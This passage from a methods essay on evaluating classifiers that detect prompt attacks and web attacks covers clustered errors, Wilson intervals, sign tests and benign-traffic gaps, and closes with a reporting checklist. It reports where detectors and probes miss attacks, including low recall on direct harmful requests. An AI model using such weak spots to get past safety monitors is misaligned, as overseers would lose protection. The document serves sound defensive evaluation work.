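Points of AUC and points of accuracy are not interchangeable, so a fair comparison needs both kinds of interval for the same measure. Fomin's sample-weighted accuracy is 81.8%. Treating the 105,034 examples as independent gives a margin of 0.2 points. Miller's clustered standard error allows for examples that come in groups:

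clustered standard error = (1/N) √( Σ over groups (Σ over examples in the group (s − s̄))² )

Here s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the overall accuracy, and N is the number of examples. The deviations within a group largely cancel before the squaring if the errors are unrelated, but add up if the classifier tends to get whole groups right or wrong.

Miller calculated a clustered standard error for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and it was three times the ordinary one. For Fomin's corpus, with each dataset treated as a cluster, the clustered standard error is 4.2 points, about 35 times the ordinary one. By this measure, the 105,034 examples provide as much information about new datasets as roughly 85 independent prompts would.

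Unequal sizes make this worse. If dataset i has weight wᵢ in the average, the between-dataset part of the variance is τ² Σ wᵢ², so the average is only as precise as one over this many equally weighted datasets:

effective number of datasets = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

When datasets are weighted by sample count, Fomin's 17 have an effective number of 10.7, and the 29 in *Latent Undertow* have one of 18.5. Including all 3 million OpenOrca examples would have cut the effective number for *Latent Undertow* to 1.1. An interval calculated from the number of examples would have shrunk to a few hundredths of a point, making the result look more certain even though it depended almost entirely on one dataset.

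NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The same can happen when the sample consists of datasets instead of questions. MultiMax clearly labelled more of these 168,440 examples correctly than the attention probe did, but that is weak evidence that it would do better on new datasets.

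An operator who deploys a classifier in one setting may want to know how it will do on that one new source, rather than either average. For the attention probe, a conventional 95% prediction interval for accuracy on a single new dataset runs from about 27% to beyond 100%, which provides almost no information. The probe's accuracy was below 50% on four of the 29 datasets, which is more useful to know.

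### Treating public datasets as a random sample

The 10-point margin has its usual meaning only if the 29 datasets are a random sample from a population that also includes the next dataset, but nobody drew them that way. If real traffic differs systematically from public datasets, the interval is centred on the wrong value, and adding more public datasets will only narrow it around that value.

The datasets are not independent. Three of the 29 contain Python exercises or code, and all five probes scored at least 96.5% on each of them. Counting these three as one dataset would lower the attention probe's average from 81.3% to 80.0%. The folds also share training data, since each dataset is tested in one fold and used for training in the other 28. Replacing HarmBench with another dataset would therefore also change the result on AdvBench, which the variance formula does not account for.

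With very few datasets, even the spread between them is hard to estimate. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of having few sources, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals computed by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. In a similar test on coding tasks from two software repositories, the intervals contained it 53% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups.

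Qiu's remedy is to take the between-source variance from earlier evaluations. A tester with three held-out datasets could use the standard deviation of 25 to 30 points from *Latent Undertow*, which would give a standard error of 14 to 17 points for the mean of the three. This is only a rough guide, because the spread depends on the classifier and the corpus. For Fomin's probe, for example, the standard deviation is 16 points. Even that would give a standard error of 9 points, so the average over three datasets would be a poor predictor of accuracy on a fourth.

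### Small folds and a minimum size

Of the 25 scam scenarios in *Latent Undertow*, the mean linear probe caught 16, or 64%. For a proportion p from n prompts, Wilson's interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 out of 25, it runs from about 45% to 80%.

The familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer here but fails when p is near 0 or 1. The attention probe caught all 25 scams, for which the familiar formula gives a zero-width interval at 100% and Wilson's method gives an interval from 87% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that Wilson's method and simple Bayesian intervals were reliable in small samples, while the familiar formula gave intervals that were too narrow.

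Even 25 prompts can be enough to show that one probe is better than another. The attention probe caught all nine scams that the mean linear probe missed, and missed none that the mean linear probe caught. If the two were equally good, the probability that all nine disagreements would favour the same probe is 2 × (½)⁹, or about 0.004. The attention probe is therefore very likely better on scams like these at a threshold of 0.5, though scams collected by someone else might give a different result.

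*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tests detectors of attacks on websites, holding out seven attack families in turn. Its averages and main statistical tests use only the three families with at least 1,000 held-out attacks. It treats the other four, which range from 23 attacks on a flaw called Shellshock to 427 SQL injections, as case studies and reports Wilson intervals for them. At a very strict threshold, a commercial model called Jev flagged 21 of the 23 Shellshock attacks (91%), with an interval from 73% to 98%.

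This rule prevents a headline result from depending on 23 attacks, but a minimum of 1,000 is stricter than necessary when averaging over datasets. A result from a dataset with 100 prompts has a standard error of at most 5 points. If the standard deviation between datasets is 26 points, this error raises the variance of that dataset's result by less than 4%. Dropping the dataset would usually make the average less precise than keeping it.

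In Fomin's corpus, requiring at least 1,000 attacks per dataset would also exclude AdvBench and HarmBench from the main results, leaving none for direct harmful requests. Yet the probe's recall on HarmBench is 42.8%, with an interval of 38% to 48%, which is precise enough to show that it misses more than half of such prompts.

Medical researchers avoid a cut-off by adjusting the weights. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, a plan for a study of depression, holds out each clinical study in turn and combines the results by random-effects meta-analysis. In its usual form, this gives each result the weight

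wᵢ = 1 / (τ² + sᵢ²)

where sᵢ is the standard error within study i. With τ at 26 points, the 25 scams would get 88% as much weight as BIPIA's 15,000 examples. Noise in the smallest datasets is therefore a weak reason to weight by sample when results vary this much between datasets.

A large fold doesn't remove variation between training runs. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained a text classifier, ModernBERT, ten times on the same data with the same settings. They tested it on 2,858 held-out path traversal attacks, which try to reach files that a website does not mean to expose. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign requests, the share caught ranged from 50% to 81% across the ten runs, while the sampling margin for any single run is less than 2 points. Every run caught at least 98.4% of attacks from the families it was trained on, so an in-distribution test could not have identified the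 runs that did well on path traversal. Fomin's logistic regression doesn't have this variation because it gives the same result every time it is trained on the same data.

### Nine attack datasets and one benign pool

David and Fomin, who tested the added classification instruction described earlier, designed their study to limit the influence of large datasets. They take at most 2,000 prompts from each dataset and weight the nine attack sets equally, even though the largest sets have about ten times as many attacks as the smallest.

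Only four of the nine datasets have their own benign examples, so the other five need the shared benign pool to give usable AUCs. The table shows the gains from naming the classes "malicious" and "benign", with added intervals calculated from the published AUCs.

| Language model | Mean gain in AUC (points) | 95% interval | Datasets that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0.5 to 7.1 | 8 of 9 |
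| Gemma-4-12B | 3.2 | 0.7 to 5.7 | 8 of 9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6 | −1.0 to 2.1 | 6 of 9 |

The headline gain of up to about 4 points comes from Llama, where Deepset and HarmBench account for about 60% of the total improvement.

David and Fomin test these gains with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the nine changes by size and compares the increases with the decreases. Nine changes can have 2⁹ = 512 patterns of signs. Even if all nine datasets improve, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/512, or 0.004. The number of datasets sets the limit:

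| Datasets | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.002 |
| 17 | 0.00002 |

With five datasets, this test can't reach the usual 0.05 significance level. Nine are enough for one comparison but not for many. David and Fomin tried seven added texts on three models, which makes 21 comparisons. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest for multiple tests, would require a p-value below 0.0024, which this test can't produce from nine datasets however well an instruction works.

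The researchers rely partly on a sign test because, as they acknowledge, these tests have little power. AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, and they report p < 0.001. That is true only of a one-sided test (p = 0.0008); a two-sided test gives p = 0.0015. The calculation also treats the 27 results as independent, although all three models were tested on the same prompts. If a dataset suits the instruction, AUC may rise for all three models, as it did on HarmBench (by 3.6 to 10.2 points).

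Averaging over the three models first leaves one value per dataset and removes this problem. All nine averages are positive, ranging from 0.5 points on SafeGuard to 6.9 on HarmBench, with a mean of 2.5 and a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.2. A two-sided sign test on the nine gives p = 0.004. The improvement remains statistically significant under this stricter analysis, though it is smaller than the headline figure.

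The nine AUCs are dependent in a second way, because they all use the same benign pool. If the instruction lowers the scores of those benign prompts, all nine AUCs rise together, so nine improvements could reflect a single change in the benign scores. Attack and benign scores can also come from classifiers trained in different folds, so David and Fomin base their conclusions on changes in AUC rather than on its absolute level. But the changes could be affected too if the instruction makes scores from different folds more comparable.

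Nine datasets can be enough to answer a question if the effect varies little between them. On Llama, using the real class names instead of the labels "A" and "B" raised AUC by an average of 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points across the nine. David and Fomin could therefore rule out an average difference of 2 points or more (p = 0.004), again assuming that the datasets are independent. By contrast, the difference between the attention probe and MultiMax had a standard deviation of 15 points, so even 29 datasets were too few to show which was better.

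### New kinds of benign traffic

The benign pool comes from four collections of ordinary instructions and chat prompts. However many prompts they contain, these collections are at most four examples of what harmless traffic can look like. An interval calculated from the nine attack datasets does not include the uncertainty that comes from having so few benign sources.

The possible effect on AUC is easy to calculate. If a share q of benign traffic is of a new kind, then

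AUC on real traffic = (1 − q) × AUC against the pool + q × AUC against the new kind

Suppose the AUC is 0.94 against the pool but 0.30 against harmless tool conversations, because the probe scores most of those conversations above most attacks. If tool conversations make up a fifth of benign traffic, the overall AUC is 0.81. We could not predict this drop from results on the nine attack datasets.

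Five probes in *Latent Undertow* flagged nearly all of APIGen-MT's harmless tool conversations but accepted at least 99.8% of the instructions in Dolly, which is also in David and Fomin's pool. David and Fomin's benchmarks are chat-style, and they call any extension of their claims to tool transcripts a conjecture.

Adding one more benign source may not be enough. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that Jev gave a probability above 0.5 to only 0.6% of benign requests recorded on real websites, but to 91.8% of those from an older benchmark, ECML/PKDD 2007. With benign traffic from a third source, a simulated web shop, Jev still caught at least 99.8% of every held-out attack family at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign requests. A tester who had added only the web shop would therefore have missed the false positives on ECML/PKDD 2007.

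### A reporting checklist

1. **A Wilson interval for every rate.** Print it beside the counts for each held-out dataset.

2. **The target of each interval.** State whether it describes new prompts from the same datasets or new datasets. An interval that counts every prompt as independent answers only the first question.

3. **The number of datasets.** Miller recommends printing the number of groups beside the number of questions. If the average gives datasets unequal weights, add the effective number.

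4. **The spread.** Report the standard deviation between datasets and the worst few results along with the mean. Do this separately for recall and false positives, and say how many datasets each is based on.

5. **Differences within datasets.** When comparing two classifiers, subtract their results on each dataset before averaging. If several language models or probe designs were tested on the same datasets, average over them before running a significance test.

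6. **Every comparison tried.** List all the variants, including those that did not help, and give the smallest p-value that the number of datasets allows.

7. **Related datasets.** Name those that share a source, template or goal. Recalculate the main result with each such group merged, and again without the most influential dataset.

8. **Rules set in advance.** Fix the minimum size for claims about a single dataset, the choice of average and the main comparisons before seeing any held-out scores. Kisielewicz and colleagues wrote down their primary comparisons before their first held-out run and marked the models they added later.

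9. **Repeated training.** If training involves chance, train the classifier several times and report the range of held-out results.

10. **Each benign source on its own.** Report the AUC and false-positive rate against every benign dataset separately. Include at least one from the setting where the classifier will run, such as tool outputs for an agent.

11. **Scores for every prompt.** Publish them with the dataset, the fold and the true label, so that others can apply different weights or merge datasets. Free software can do much of the calculation. *evalci* (2026), for example, describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons that works from a table of individual results.
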